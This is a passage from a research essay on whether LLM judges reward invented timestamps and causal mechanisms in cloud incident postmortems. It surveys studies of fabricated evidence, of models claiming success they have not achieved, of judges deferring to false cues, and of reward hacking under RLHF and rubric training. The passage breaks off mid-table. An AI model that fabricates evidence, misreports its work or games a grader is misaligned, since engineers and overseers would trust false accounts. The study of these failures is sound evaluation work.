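For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, which are promising material for such an experiment. They tested how well eight models, including GPT-5.2, could predict the root causes and repairs. They decided against a model judge because judges tend to favour their own output, lack specialist knowledge and score inconsistently. Instead, they measured how similar each prediction was to what the engineers had written, though they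 concede that a prediction can score well on similarity and still name the wrong cause. The collection also has no telemetry, so it can't be used to check which of the engineers' own causal links were supported.

### Evidence from neighbouring tasks

A legal exam is one of the closer comparisons, because a legal opinion, like a postmortem, has to connect specific evidence to a conclusion. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded papers that models had written for a Polish qualifying exam, with access to the grading criteria and a correct legal analysis. Its marks for style and language were close to those of the human examiners, but its marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic were much higher. It largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners had found. It gave Claude's paper 90 points and Bielik's, which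 was much worse, 85. However, nobody varied the amount of detail in the papers, so we don't know whether the specific provisions led GPT-4o to give higher marks.

Judges also give credit for work that an AI agent only appears to have done. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports 143 positive scores that the record of the agent's actions didn't support. The judge had often mistaken plausible text for a completed task. A postmortem that falsely claims "we checked the database log" might benefit in the same way. The 143 cases don't give an error rate, because the audit covered only positive scores that met certain rules, and another model decided which were unsupported.

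*BiasScope* (2026) describes an "elaboration bias" toward detailed information, even if the details add no accuracy, and an "action bias" toward specific advice, even if caution would be wiser. Both would favour Report B over Report A. But *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a judge in a network operations centre might prefer a long, vague troubleshooting guide to one precise command. In that hypothetical case, the judge would prefer the vaguer answer because it is longer, so any test of specifics has to control for length.

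### False timestamps and false citations

Some model judges reward fake citations, while the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested mostly penalized them. Fake citations and invented timestamps both look checkable, but I would be cautious about applying either result to timestamps. A quotation from Nelson Mandela stands out in an answer about birds, whereas exact times are normal in a postmortem, so a judge has little reason to mark down 14:02:41. A timestamp also adds a claim about the incident itself. A judge with the database log could look up 14:02:41, refute Report C's deadlock and lower the score, while a judge without the log might raise the score because the precise time looks like a sign of careful work.

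The evidence about mechanisms is better, since Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations made judges accept more wrong answers. An invented mechanism would therefore probably raise a postmortem's score when the judge has no telemetry. But we can't infer from this finding how large the rise would be, or whether exact times would add to it.

### Models that invent causal links

Researchers noticed early on that models could name the right cause of an incident but add false details. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested three systems built on GPT-4 on incidents from Microsoft. One put similar past incidents into the prompt, another also told the model to think step by step, and the third was an agent that could search past incidents itself. Two of the researchers read the answers and made a separate category for those that named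 the correct cause but included unrelated factual errors. These errors were often descriptions of repairs that never happened, such as restarting a cluster.

| System | Correct answers | Correct, with false additions | Wrong answers with factual errors | Text similarity (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents in the prompt | 38 | 10 | 29 of 59 | 20.3 |
| Past incidents, step by step | 38 | 1 | 11 of 59 | 19.9 |
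| Agent with search | 34 | 0 | 4 of 63 | 17.4 |

The last column measures how much wording an answer shares with the engineers' own account. The system that made up the most scored highest, and the agent, which made up the least, scored lowest. Part of the reason may be that the agent declined to name a cause in 39 of its 63 wrong answers, and "there isn't enough evidence" shares few words with a real root cause. A model judge might be more discerning than a count of shared words, but invention did not visibly lower scores under this method.

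Sometimes a model invents only the causal link between two real events. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product, describes a test in which someone asked OpenAI's Codex for the root cause of an incident that had never occurred. Codex found real connection errors in the checkout logs and attributed them to a restart of the product-catalog service 74 minutes earlier. The vendor has an interest in such stories, but the example is useful because both events were in the records, so checking the times against the logs would not have revealed the mistake.

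### Sixteen reasoning failures

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these inventions. The researchers used injected faults from two test applications, turned the telemetry into alerts, and described each application as a graph of its components and their connections. For each fault, a model had to propose three root causes, each with a justification and the path the failure had taken. Across 48,000 runs, the researchers varied the model, the form of the evidence, and whether the model answered at once, used tools as it went, or planned first.

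From a sample of 170 outputs, they compiled a list of 16 reasoning failures. Five of them are especially relevant to invented postmortems. The examples below are constructed, and use the incident with the connection pool:

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Citing an alert, metric, log or trace that doesn't exist | "The garbage-collection log shows a 4.2-second pause." There is no such log. |
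| Temporal misordering | Blaming an event that came after its supposed effect | "Slow checkouts at 14:04 caused the waits at 14:03." |
| Spurious causal attribution | Claiming a causal link that neither the alerts nor the graph supports | "A slow payments service delayed checkout." Payments stayed normal. |
| Unjustified instance specificity | Blaming one copy of a service on evidence about the whole service | "The third copy of checkout was faulty." The telemetry doesn't distinguish between copies. |
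| Evidential insufficiency | Relying on real evidence that is too weak for the claim | "The configuration change caused the delay, because it happened two minutes earlier." |

The other failures are more about how a model investigates. A model may misread a metric, blame the component that only reported a problem, or choose its evidence arbitrarily. It may settle on one explanation too early, keep an explanation that later evidence contradicts, or treat imagined tool output as real. The list also includes rambling speculation, repetition, logical fallacies, self-contradiction and bad arithmetic.

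GPT-5 then checked 3,073 traces (records of a model's reasoning, tool calls and results) for these failures and found about five per trace on average. The University of Waterloo's project page, *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, lists fabricated evidence and evidential insufficiency as the most common.

The researchers also used software, rather than GPT-5, to test whether each proposed path existed in the application's graph. When Qwen 3 (32B) answered at once, its first choice had the right location and type of fault in 31% of runs on one application, but only 15% of its first-choice paths existed. So in at least half of the runs where it got both right, it described a path that didn't exist. Some of these paths may contain only trivial mistakes, such as a mislabelled connection, so the figure may overstate how often the model invented a path.

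All six models in the study are open, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, and none is at the frontier. Riddell and colleagues chose them because companies may need to run such models in-house for privacy and security. The study is good evidence that models invent links, but not of how often the best current models do. The task may also have encouraged invention, because a model had to give three causes even if it was confident in only one, and the researchers noticed models "reaching" for the second and third. Postmortem templates that require a full causal chain could plausibly put similar pressure on a model with incomplete logs.

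### How far to trust GPT-5's labels

To test the labels, two of the researchers independently reviewed 30 of the traces and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agreed on 96% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa would be (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.92.

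That is very high agreement, but 30 traces are only 1% of the total. A failure that occurs in one trace in ten would appear about three times in the sample, so the overall kappa is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 detects any particular failure.

GPT-5's instructions also affect the counts. It had to skip the remaining checks on a proposed cause once it found fabricated evidence for that cause, so the labels probably understate failures such as temporal misordering. It was also told not to penalize "plausible speculation" that fitted the alerts and the graph. Report C's deadlock might pass as such speculation, even though the report states it as fact. GPT-5 was to mark excessive speculation only if it interfered with the analysis. Heavy hedging was one of the warning signs, but the single "probably" in Report A shouldn't count as excessive speculation.

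Even perfect labels wouldn't show whether invented timestamps and mechanisms raise a postmortem's score. GPT-5 had the alerts, definitions of each failure and instructions to look for them. A judge that sees only the postmortem and rates its quality from 1 to 10 has a very different task.

### An experiment on invented specifics

A direct test could start with 200 injected faults from several applications, each with its telemetry and fault record. For every incident, researchers would write eight postmortems, covering each combination of supported or invented links, specifics or none, and assured or hedged tone. All eight would name the same true root cause and have the same length. These are the key sentences from the four assured versions for the constructed incident:

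| | Without specifics | With specifics |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported links** | A configuration change left too few database connections. Requests had to wait, and checkout slowed down. | At 14:02 a configuration change cut the pool from 100 connections to 10. Waits rose at 14:03, and by 14:04 checkout took 4 s. |
| **Invented links** | A configuration change left too few database connections. Part of the database then failed, and checkout slowed down. | At 14:02 a configuration change cut the pool from 100 connections to 10. The orders table deadlocked at 14:02:41, and by 14:04 checkout took 4 s. |

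The hedged versions would add words like "probably" to the same links. A fair judge could reasonably treat an invented link more leniently when it is presented as a guess than when it is stated as fact, so the four assured versions are the cleanest test of how specifics affect the score.

Keeping the length equal matters because a small preference for length can hide a real effect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a constructed case where a new feature improves an app's feedback but also shortens it. The judge favors longer feedback, so its scores show no measurable effect, but a correction based on a sample of human ratings reveals that the feature helps. In the postmortem experiment, engineers with access to the telemetry could rate such a sample. To lengthen the shorter versions, the writers could add the same kind of neutral information, such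 as how many customers noticed the problem, rather than empty phrases, which current judges penalize.

Invented mechanisms would have to be as believable as the real ones. Otherwise the judge might reject them because they seem odd, and the researchers would mistake this for sensitivity to evidence. Engineers who know the software but haven't seen the telemetry could rate how plausible both kinds are.

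The experiment should also record false alarms, because a judge that calls every deadlock invented would do well on Report C but would be useless on reports of real deadlocks. *C2-Faith* (2026), which tests whether judges notice a reasoning step that doesn't follow, also runs each judge on the original, unaltered reasoning to see how often it objects to a sound step.

Asking the judge which causal link it distrusts, and why, would help. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges looked for clauses that were no longer in force. Counting a fault as caught when a judge flagged the clause for any reason, rather than only for the right one, raised the apparent success rate by 19 to 74 percentage points. A judge could similarly mark down a postmortem with an invented deadlock because it found the prose too technical.

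Finally, the rubric could determine the result. The Slips rubric directly rewards specifics, while *SREGym* (2026) uses a checklist that compares a diagnosis with the injected fault and penalizes blaming uninvolved components. A large effect under the first rubric and none under the second would suggest that the instructions caused the effect more than the judge did.

### Lift and reversal rate in numbers

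In this experiment, lift is the rise in score when a writer adds specifics while keeping the causal links, tone and length the same. Invented specifics do add false details, so for invented reports the change goes a little beyond style. Suppose the assured versions get the following average scores out of 10. All of these numbers are invented:

| | Plain (without specifics) | Vivid (with specifics) | Lift |
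|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported links** | 6.4 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| **Invented links** | 5.1 | 6.9 | 1.8 |

This judge scores reports with supported links higher when both reports are plain (6.4 to 5.1) and when both are vivid (8.0 to 6.9). But it scores the invented vivid report above the supported plain one (6.9 to 6.4). An engineer could avoid this by including real specifics from the logs, but if the logs are incomplete, the engineer's report would score lower than one whose writer made up what was missing.

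The two lifts are nearly equal, so invented specifics raise the judge's score about as much as real ones do. If the lift had been 1.6 for supported reports and 0.2 for invented ones, the judge would have some ability to tell them apart, and its preference for specifics would be much less worrying.

The reversal rate counts the incidents in which the invented vivid report outscores the supported plain one. Averages can hide this, since a few very high scores could put the invented reports ahead overall.

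Suppose this happens in 116 of the 200 incidents, or 58%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives

$$0.58 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{200}} \approx 0.58 \pm 0.07$$

or about 51% to 65%. The whole interval is above one half, so the invented report probably wins more often than not. With the same rate in only 50 incidents (29 of 50), the interval would run from 44% to 72%, and we couldn't draw that conclusion. The formula treats the incidents as independent, which is too optimistic if many of them are near-copies of the same fault.

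Specifics may not account for all of the 58%. A judge with noisy scores will sometimes score an invented report higher even when both reports are plain. If that happened in 30% of incidents, specifics would account for the other 28 percentage points. Researchers should therefore also report the rate for plain pairs.

### Results that would count against each view

If judges prefer confident, specific stories to evidence-supported ones, invented timestamps and mechanisms should clearly raise a postmortem's score and cause many reversals. A score increase close to zero would count against that view, as would a reversal rate no higher than the rate for plain pairs. Either result would have to hold for judges without telemetry, because the no-access argument is about them.

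The view that detail and confidence are fair signs of quality is harder to test. In this experiment, invented reports contain specifics exactly as often as supported ones, so specifics don't indicate whether a report is supported. A judge that rewards them could still be following a rule that works on ordinary postmortems. It would count against this view if, in the postmortems models ordinarily write, unsupported links came with exact times, named mechanisms and confident wording about as often as supported ones.

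The case for grading on checked evidence would be weaker if a judge that read only the prose nearly always ranked supported reports above invented ones, even vivid ones. Checking every link would then take a lot of work and change few rankings. The case would also be weaker if the checks missed the inventions. A grader that only confirmed that the events in a postmortem took place would have passed Codex's explanation of an incident that never happened, because the events it cited were real.

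## Whether a reference answer or access to telemetry protects the judge

Many graders give the judge a reference answer or access to the telemetry along with the postmortem. Either should reveal that Report B's root cause is false. Report C is a harder test because it names the true cause but invents the steps after it.

### Claims that the reference does not mention

A judge whose reference gives only the root cause will pass Report C. A reference that covers the whole chain of events is better, but the judge still needs a rule for claims the reference doesn't mention. Rejecting them all will penalize a writer for a real finding that the reference omits, while accepting any that don't conflict with the reference may let an invented deadlock through.

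In SLS-Bench, Iakovlev and colleagues handle this with detailed rules. Their judge, which never sees the logs, scores seven aspects of the report separately, then follows further instructions to choose an overall label, which depends mostly on the diagnosis and the course of events. Four of the seven rules matter for Report C, assuming a full reference for the constructed incident:

| Aspect | Rule | Report C |
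|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | It may be more specific than the reference, but may not turn an unresolved mechanism into a required step. | Names the right cause, but makes the deadlock a required step |
| Course of events | It must include the same trigger and the same main changes. | Has the configuration change and the slow checkout, but not the waits |
| Support | Extra details must fit the reference and rest on observations in the report. | Gives an exact time for the deadlock, but cites no log |
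| Certainty | It must hedge where the reference does. | Hedges nothing |

A judge that applied these rules well would mark Report C down while giving it some credit for the cause. However, an author can easily satisfy the rule on support by inventing evidence. If Report C's author added "the database log recorded a deadlock at 14:02:41", the claim would seem to rest on an observation, and a judge without the log couldn't tell that the observation was invented too.

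The benchmark's two judges also treat extra details differently. GPT-5.2 sometimes penalized harmless additions, such as extra values from the logs, and rewriting the instructions didn't stop it. The researchers therefore added Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was more lenient about them but missed more faults. On 50 test answers of known quality, GPT-5.2 gave the intended label 90% of the time and Sonnet 62%. Averaging the two judges is a reasonable compromise, but neither can reliably tell whether a detail is real or invented when the reference doesn't mention it.

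### Checks on the judges

Iakovlev and colleagues tested whether their judges respond to meaning or to wording. They had a model rewrite all 90 reference answers in different words, then make versions that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. The reworded answers scored 0.99 on average and the altered ones 0.17.

This is good evidence that the judges notice when a report contradicts the reference. It is weaker evidence about Report C, because the researchers didn't separately test reports that keep the reference's story but add an invented step.

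The researchers also compared the judges with a person who could see the logs. This person graded 25 reports, written by five models about the same five incidents, without knowing which model wrote each one. The person and the judges ranked the models in the same order, but this was fairly easy because the researchers had picked models spread across the whole range of scores.

The scores themselves differed more. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, got 0.95 from the person and 0.63 from the judges. The researchers attribute the higher human scores for the strongest models to the evaluator's shorter, more lenient rubric. The judges may also have marked down correct details that were missing from the reference but that someone with the logs could confirm. The study can't separate these explanations.

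### Right symptom, wrong cause

A reference gives much less protection if software only counts the words it shares with a report. ROUGE-L, one of the measures that Tran and colleagues used on public incident reports, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. A simple version of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times \text{length of the shared sequence}}{\text{words in the reference} + \text{words in the answer}}$$

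Suppose the reference is "Checkout slowed down because the connection pool was too small", which has ten words. A wrong nine-word answer, "Checkout slowed down because the payments service was frozen", shares six of those words in the same order and scores 12/19, or 0.63. A correct eleven-word answer, "Somebody cut the number of database connections from 100 to 10", shares only "the" and scores 2/21, or 0.10.

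Tran and colleagues found this problem in real predictions. For five and a half hours in July 2022, Google's customers couldn't attach files to support cases. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. A model's answer instead named "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads" and still got high scores. The researchers explain that root causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The incident summary usually gives A, so a model can copy A, get B wrong and still share many words with the reference.

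They then read 375 predicted root causes from three models and judged 99 correct. They labelled 84 of the other 276 as hallucinations, often plausible causes that the model made up. The model declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 276. GPT-4.1 was right about 34 of its 125 incidents, yet its average similarity to the references on BERTScore, a measure designed to capture meaning, was about 80 out of 100 for every provider.

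Model judges do better than a count of shared words. In the rewording test, they placed the false, altered answers far below the honest rewordings. Counting shared words would have reversed that order, because the altered answers shared 87% of their distinct words with the originals and the honest rewordings shared only 56%.

### Judges that can inspect the evidence

A judge with access to telemetry doesn't depend on what a reference happens to include, but it may not base its verdict on what it finds. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) showed this with judges that could run code, query databases and open files. These judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving records from one database to another or fixing a bug.

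The researchers first had a judge assess each case three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested four judges on five sets of tasks for which software could establish the right answer.

In one case, an agent had to migrate 200 rows of a database. Without the cue, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. With the cue, it confirmed the same 200 rows, but then deferred to the "expert", lowered its score to 0.70 and failed the agent.

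Every judge had some correct verdicts overturned on every set of tasks, up to 40% in the worst combination of judge and task set. The average for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 18%. Even a note whose author admitted only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they had taken more investigative steps, while the two open-weight judges did so less often when they had taken more. These are only correlations, and a difficult case could lead a judge both to take more steps and to change its verdict.

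The researchers had a panel of three models, including one of the four judges, compare the judges' work with and without the cue. In 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' overturned verdicts, the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to agree with the cue. A judge that does this could check the payments metrics, find that payments never froze, and still accept Report B. The open-weight judges more often stopped early or made up evidence for the new verdict.

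### False cues and persuasive reports

The cue was a separate note about what the verdict should be, and it offered no evidence. A persuasive postmortem is the work under review, so the judge has a reason to question it. It also contains specific claims that the judge can look up, and it normally doesn't claim that an expert has approved it.

Two results suggest that a report would have less influence than the cue did. Placing the cue in the middle of the agent's record, where it looked like part of the work, reduced its effect by about half. On four of the five sets of tasks, it was also easier to make a judge reject good work than accept bad work, and Report B would succeed only if the judge accepted bad work.

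But Report B shares some of the features that made the cue effective. A cue influenced the judge more when it asserted something than when it asked the judge to check, and "definitely" worked better than "might". Attributing the claim to an expert also helped, and an author could add this to a report by writing "the database team has confirmed the deadlock". Brown and colleagues didn't test reports of this kind, so we can't use their figures to estimate how often a judge with telemetry would accept one.

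They did test four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column matters because a false cue always pointed away from the judge's original verdict, so it was sometimes right when the judge had been wrong:

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidelines drawn from the judge's past work | 8% | 13% |
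| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass to audit failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning is easy to add and clearly worth having, although it also removed many useful corrections. Its success probably somewhat overstates its effectiveness, since the researchers knew what kind of cue the judge would see when they wrote it.

### Checking one claim at a time

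A judge could also assess each claim in a postmortem before it forms an opinion of the whole report:

1. Split the report into causal links, each of the form "A led to B".
2. For each link, write down what the telemetry should contain if the link is true, and what it should contain if the link is false.
3. Search for that evidence.
4. Mark the link as supported, contradicted or not determinable.

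Missing evidence contradicts a claim only if the system would have recorded the event. The constructed shop has no garbage-collection logs, so their silence about a 4.2-second pause means nothing. Reports B and C would get these marks:

| Claimed link | Telemetry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| **B:** A garbage-collection pause froze payments. | Payments stayed normal. | Contradicted |
| **B:** The freeze made checkout requests time out and retry. | Payments stayed normal. | Contradicted |
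| **B:** The retries used up the connections. | No record of retries | Not determinable |
| **B:** The lack of connections slowed checkout. | Waits rose at 14:03 and latency at 14:04. | Supported |
| **C:** The smaller pool caused a shortage of connections. | The pool shrank at 14:02 and waits rose at 14:03. | Supported |
| **C:** The shortage deadlocked the orders table. | No database log | Not determinable |
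| **C:** The deadlock forced a switch to the standby. | No database log | Not determinable |
| **C:** The standby's empty cache slowed checkout. | No database log | Not determinable |

The telemetry contradicts nothing in Report C, because there is no database log to check. Access to the telemetry then protects the judge only if the judge counts unsupported certainty as a fault. A rule that penalizes only contradicted claims would not penalize Report C, and would encourage authors to invent details where the system keeps no logs. A better rule would penalize a link that is "not determinable" when the author states it as fact, but not when the author presents it as a guess. GPT-5 did a similar job when it labelled reasoning failures for Riddell and colleagues, but its instructions allowed some plausible speculation.

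The judge has to mark links rather than events, because an explanation can falsely link two real events, as Codex's does with the restart and the connection errors. To mark that link as supported, the judge would need evidence connecting the two events, for example that the errors began soon after the restart and affected only requests to the restarted service.

The checklist in Brown and colleagues' experiment is a discouraging precedent, because it only reduced harmful changes from 18% to 16%. It required the judge to list the criteria for success and cite specific evidence for each. But the same judge saw the false cue throughout and gave the final verdict, so it could still override its own findings.

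A stricter version could remove that opportunity by having a separate judge check each link without seeing the rest of the postmortem or anyone else's opinion of it, and having software compute the score from the marks. Tapwal and colleagues' locked evidence works similarly, and it nearly eliminated the effect of an assured tone. The judge should also have to quote the log entry it relies on, so that a program can confirm that the entry exists. This would take more work than a single reading, and it wouldn't help if the judge overlooked a link in the first step or misread a real log entry.

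### Faults that the telemetry does not identify

A grader with a perfect record of the faults researchers introduced can still reward the wrong report, because the telemetry may not contain enough evidence to identify those faults.

Suppose the log entry for the configuration change at 14:02 is missing from the constructed incident. A careful author would write that checkout ran short of database connections for reasons the telemetry doesn't show. An author who guessed that somebody had cut the pool from 100 to 10 would match the fault record exactly. A grader that compares both reports with the record would prefer the guess.

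Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that OpenRCA has cases like this, and gives three examples from the bank's telemetry:

- The label is high memory usage on a database server, but memory was at about 98% before, during and after the fault.
- The label is high disk usage on one web server, but 13 components behaved abnormally, and many of them had more anomalies than the labelled one.
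- The label is high processor load on a component called IG01, but another component, IG02, followed nearly the same pattern, and IG01's latency actually fell during the incident.

In the third case, the honest answer might be "IG01 or IG02, and the telemetry doesn't distinguish between them". OpenRCA would give this answer no credit, but an agent that picked one at random would be right half the time if those were the only two candidates.

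Traversal sells a product for diagnosing incidents and uses these cases to promote it. Three of the bank's 136 cases also don't show how common the problem is. The first case is less conclusive than it looks, because the account covers only the memory metric, and a fault missing from one metric may still appear in the logs or traces.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Gopal and Krishnan examined 70 cases from one of OpenRCA's two online-market systems. The labelled component had abnormal metrics in 69 of them, and in 65, some of those abnormal readings fell within a minute of the labelled time.

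However, Gopal and Krishnan started their audit from the label and checked whether there was evidence for it. Someone who already knows the answer can often find evidence that wouldn't have singled it out. The web server with the full disk could pass such an audit because it had anomalies, but Traversal complains that a dozen other components had them too. Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge this limit and treat their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum. They also didn't audit the bank's cases, so their figures don't bear directly on the three examples.

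Their other experiment is better evidence that many labels can be recovered. They used the labelled cases from one market system to derive rules for recognizing faults, then gave the rules to an agent working on the other system. With the same extracted evidence, the agent solved 28 of 78 cases with the rules, up from 11 without them. In the additional cases, the telemetry probably contained the answer, but the agent hadn't known how to read it. Some of the rules may describe patterns specific to this benchmark rather than faults in general.

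For the bank cases, *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract the abnormal readings and two models to choose among them. At least one model solved each of 75 cases, and both failed on the other 61. A few of the 75 may be lucky guesses, particularly where the question asked only for one of eight possible reasons. Wang and colleagues attribute most shared failures to real ambiguity, such as whether a network was delaying packets or losing them. But two models working from the same extracted evidence could also share a blind spot, so some of the 61 cases may be solvable.

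These results suggest that engineers could infer many of OpenRCA's labels from the telemetry, but probably not all of them. To find out which, researchers could give the telemetry to engineers who haven't seen the labels. If the engineers can't agree on a cause, or agree on the wrong one, the grader should accept a report that lists the possibilities and explains why the evidence isn't enough to choose between them.

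Iakovlev and colleagues build some of this into their reference answers by instructing the model that writes each one to include only what shows up in the logs, even though that model has the whole design of the incident. One reference describes an outage in which an overloaded database caused health checks to fail and users to get errors. It labels this diagnosis "moderately supported" and notes that the logs don't prove why the database became overloaded. A report that confidently attributed the overload to a surge in traffic would lose marks for certainty under the benchmark's rules, even if a surge was the true cause.

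## Whether training on a judge's scores breeds invented explanations

A judge that wrongly ranks two finished postmortems produces one bad ranking, but a small bias can add up when developers use the judge's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model writes many reports, the judge scores them, and training makes the kinds of report that scored well more common. The judge then scores the next batch, which already contains more of them.

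### A small bias, repeated

Take the hypothetical judge from the proposed experiment, which preferred the invented report in 58% of incidents. Suppose that 20% of a model's reports have invented links, which is odds of 0.25, and that each round of training multiplies these odds by 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38. After *n* rounds:

$$\text{odds} = 0.25 \times \left(\frac{0.58}{0.42}\right)^n \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\text{odds}}{1 + \text{odds}}$$

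The table shows the share of invented reports for this judge and two others:

| Comparisons won by invented reports | Start | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 20% | 26% | 40% | 56% | 86% |
| 52% | 20% | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| 42% | 20% | 15% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

A judge that prefers the invented report 52% of the time is close to chance, yet after 20 rounds of training on its scores, most reports would also be invented. The last row shows that repetition helps just as much when the judge favors evidence-supported reports.

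This calculation assumes only two kinds of report and a fixed win rate. A real model could learn to put true specifics from the logs into its supported reports, which might then start to win. It could also get better at inventing links. The calculation also omits the penalty developers usually apply when a model drifts far from its starting point, which slows or stops the growth of invented explanations. And training can only reinforce what a model already writes some of the time, so if a model never invented links, there would be none to reinforce.

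The bias also has to be uneven, because a judge that gave every report an extra point wouldn't favor any report over another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant, so it can't explain why those scores rise during training while a stronger judge's scores fall.

### Training on human approval

The best evidence that such drift misleads people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model usually learns to predict people's judgments and then supplies the reward.

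The researchers trained one model to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. They used two different reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded a second model for writing programs that passed their two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to try only a few simple tests.

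Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
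| Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself.

The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training. The evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training, and people found it more convincing afterwards. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. This part of the study was qualitative, so it suggests that training made the invented evidence more convincing but doesn't show that it became more frequent. For postmortems, that would mean a more believable Report C, which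 the worked case doesn't account for.

The evaluators were people working under time pressure, and the models were small, with 7 billion parameters. A model judge doesn't get tired, but without telemetry it has less to check against than these people had.

### Training on stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and the other with a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad.

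To see how this affects training, the researchers asked a Llama model to state its confidence in some of its training answers and left the reward model uncorrected. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 are correct, its error is 30 points.

When the model answered directly, the error rose on five of six question sets, for example from 46 to 55 points on TruthfulQA. When it reasoned first, the error rose on four. The two exceptions were arithmetic and counting, where accuracy had improved a lot, which by itself shrinks the gap.

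Leng and colleagues also describe ordinary training, without the confidence questions, as harmful to calibration, but their results are mixed. The Llama model's error on direct answers rose on only two of the six sets. The harm is clearest when the stated confidence is included in the text the reward model scores and can be rewarded, as their explanation predicts. However, a confidence number at the end of an answer is different from an assured tone, so a reward model might not respond to a missing "probably" in the same way.

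### Training on rubrics

More recent work uses a model judge with a rubric as the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise in a judge's scores mostly averages out over many answers, but bias doesn't, so a model can raise its score by writing whatever the judge overrates. The usual name for this is "reward hacking."

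The simplest way for a model to game a judge is to claim success. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes trained models whose answers got high scores for asserting that they were correct. The scores fell when the researchers regraded the answers with a judge that couldn't give credit for such claims alone and had to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. That judge would deny credit to a postmortem that only asserts that "the evidence confirms this explanation", but it wouldn't stop one that quotes a made-up log entry.

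Training on a rubric can also make a model worse when the judge applies the rubric correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges without a rubric compared a rubric-trained model with the original on scales from 1 to 7. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. It had learned to satisfy the listed criteria while getting worse at qualities the rubric left out.

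*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in clinical consultations. Training raised coverage by five points and lowered appropriateness by 28, to less than half its starting level. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two of three pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna in nearly all.

Model judges made these assessments too, so the 0.85-point loss for factual correctness is a drop in their ratings, not a count of errors. Still, a bias toward thorough-looking answers would have favoured the trained models, but the judges preferred the untrained ones. Part of this preference may come from a bias against padding, which is strong in recent judges.

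A postmortem rubric could easily have this flaw if it gives points for a full causal chain and takes none off for false links.

Researchers have proposed several repairs. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at every step so that the model never trains on the same version twice, but neither method gives the judge telemetry.

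### Rewarding inspected evidence

None of these experiments trained a model to explain incidents. The closest to that are the training runs on DataTrace, in which Kwok and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to find faults in data pipelines. They tested each version on about 500 held-out attempts:

| Training | Correct | Correct answers without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
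| None | 29.2% | 16.3% |
| Fine-tuning on fixed examples | 17.1% | 52.1% |
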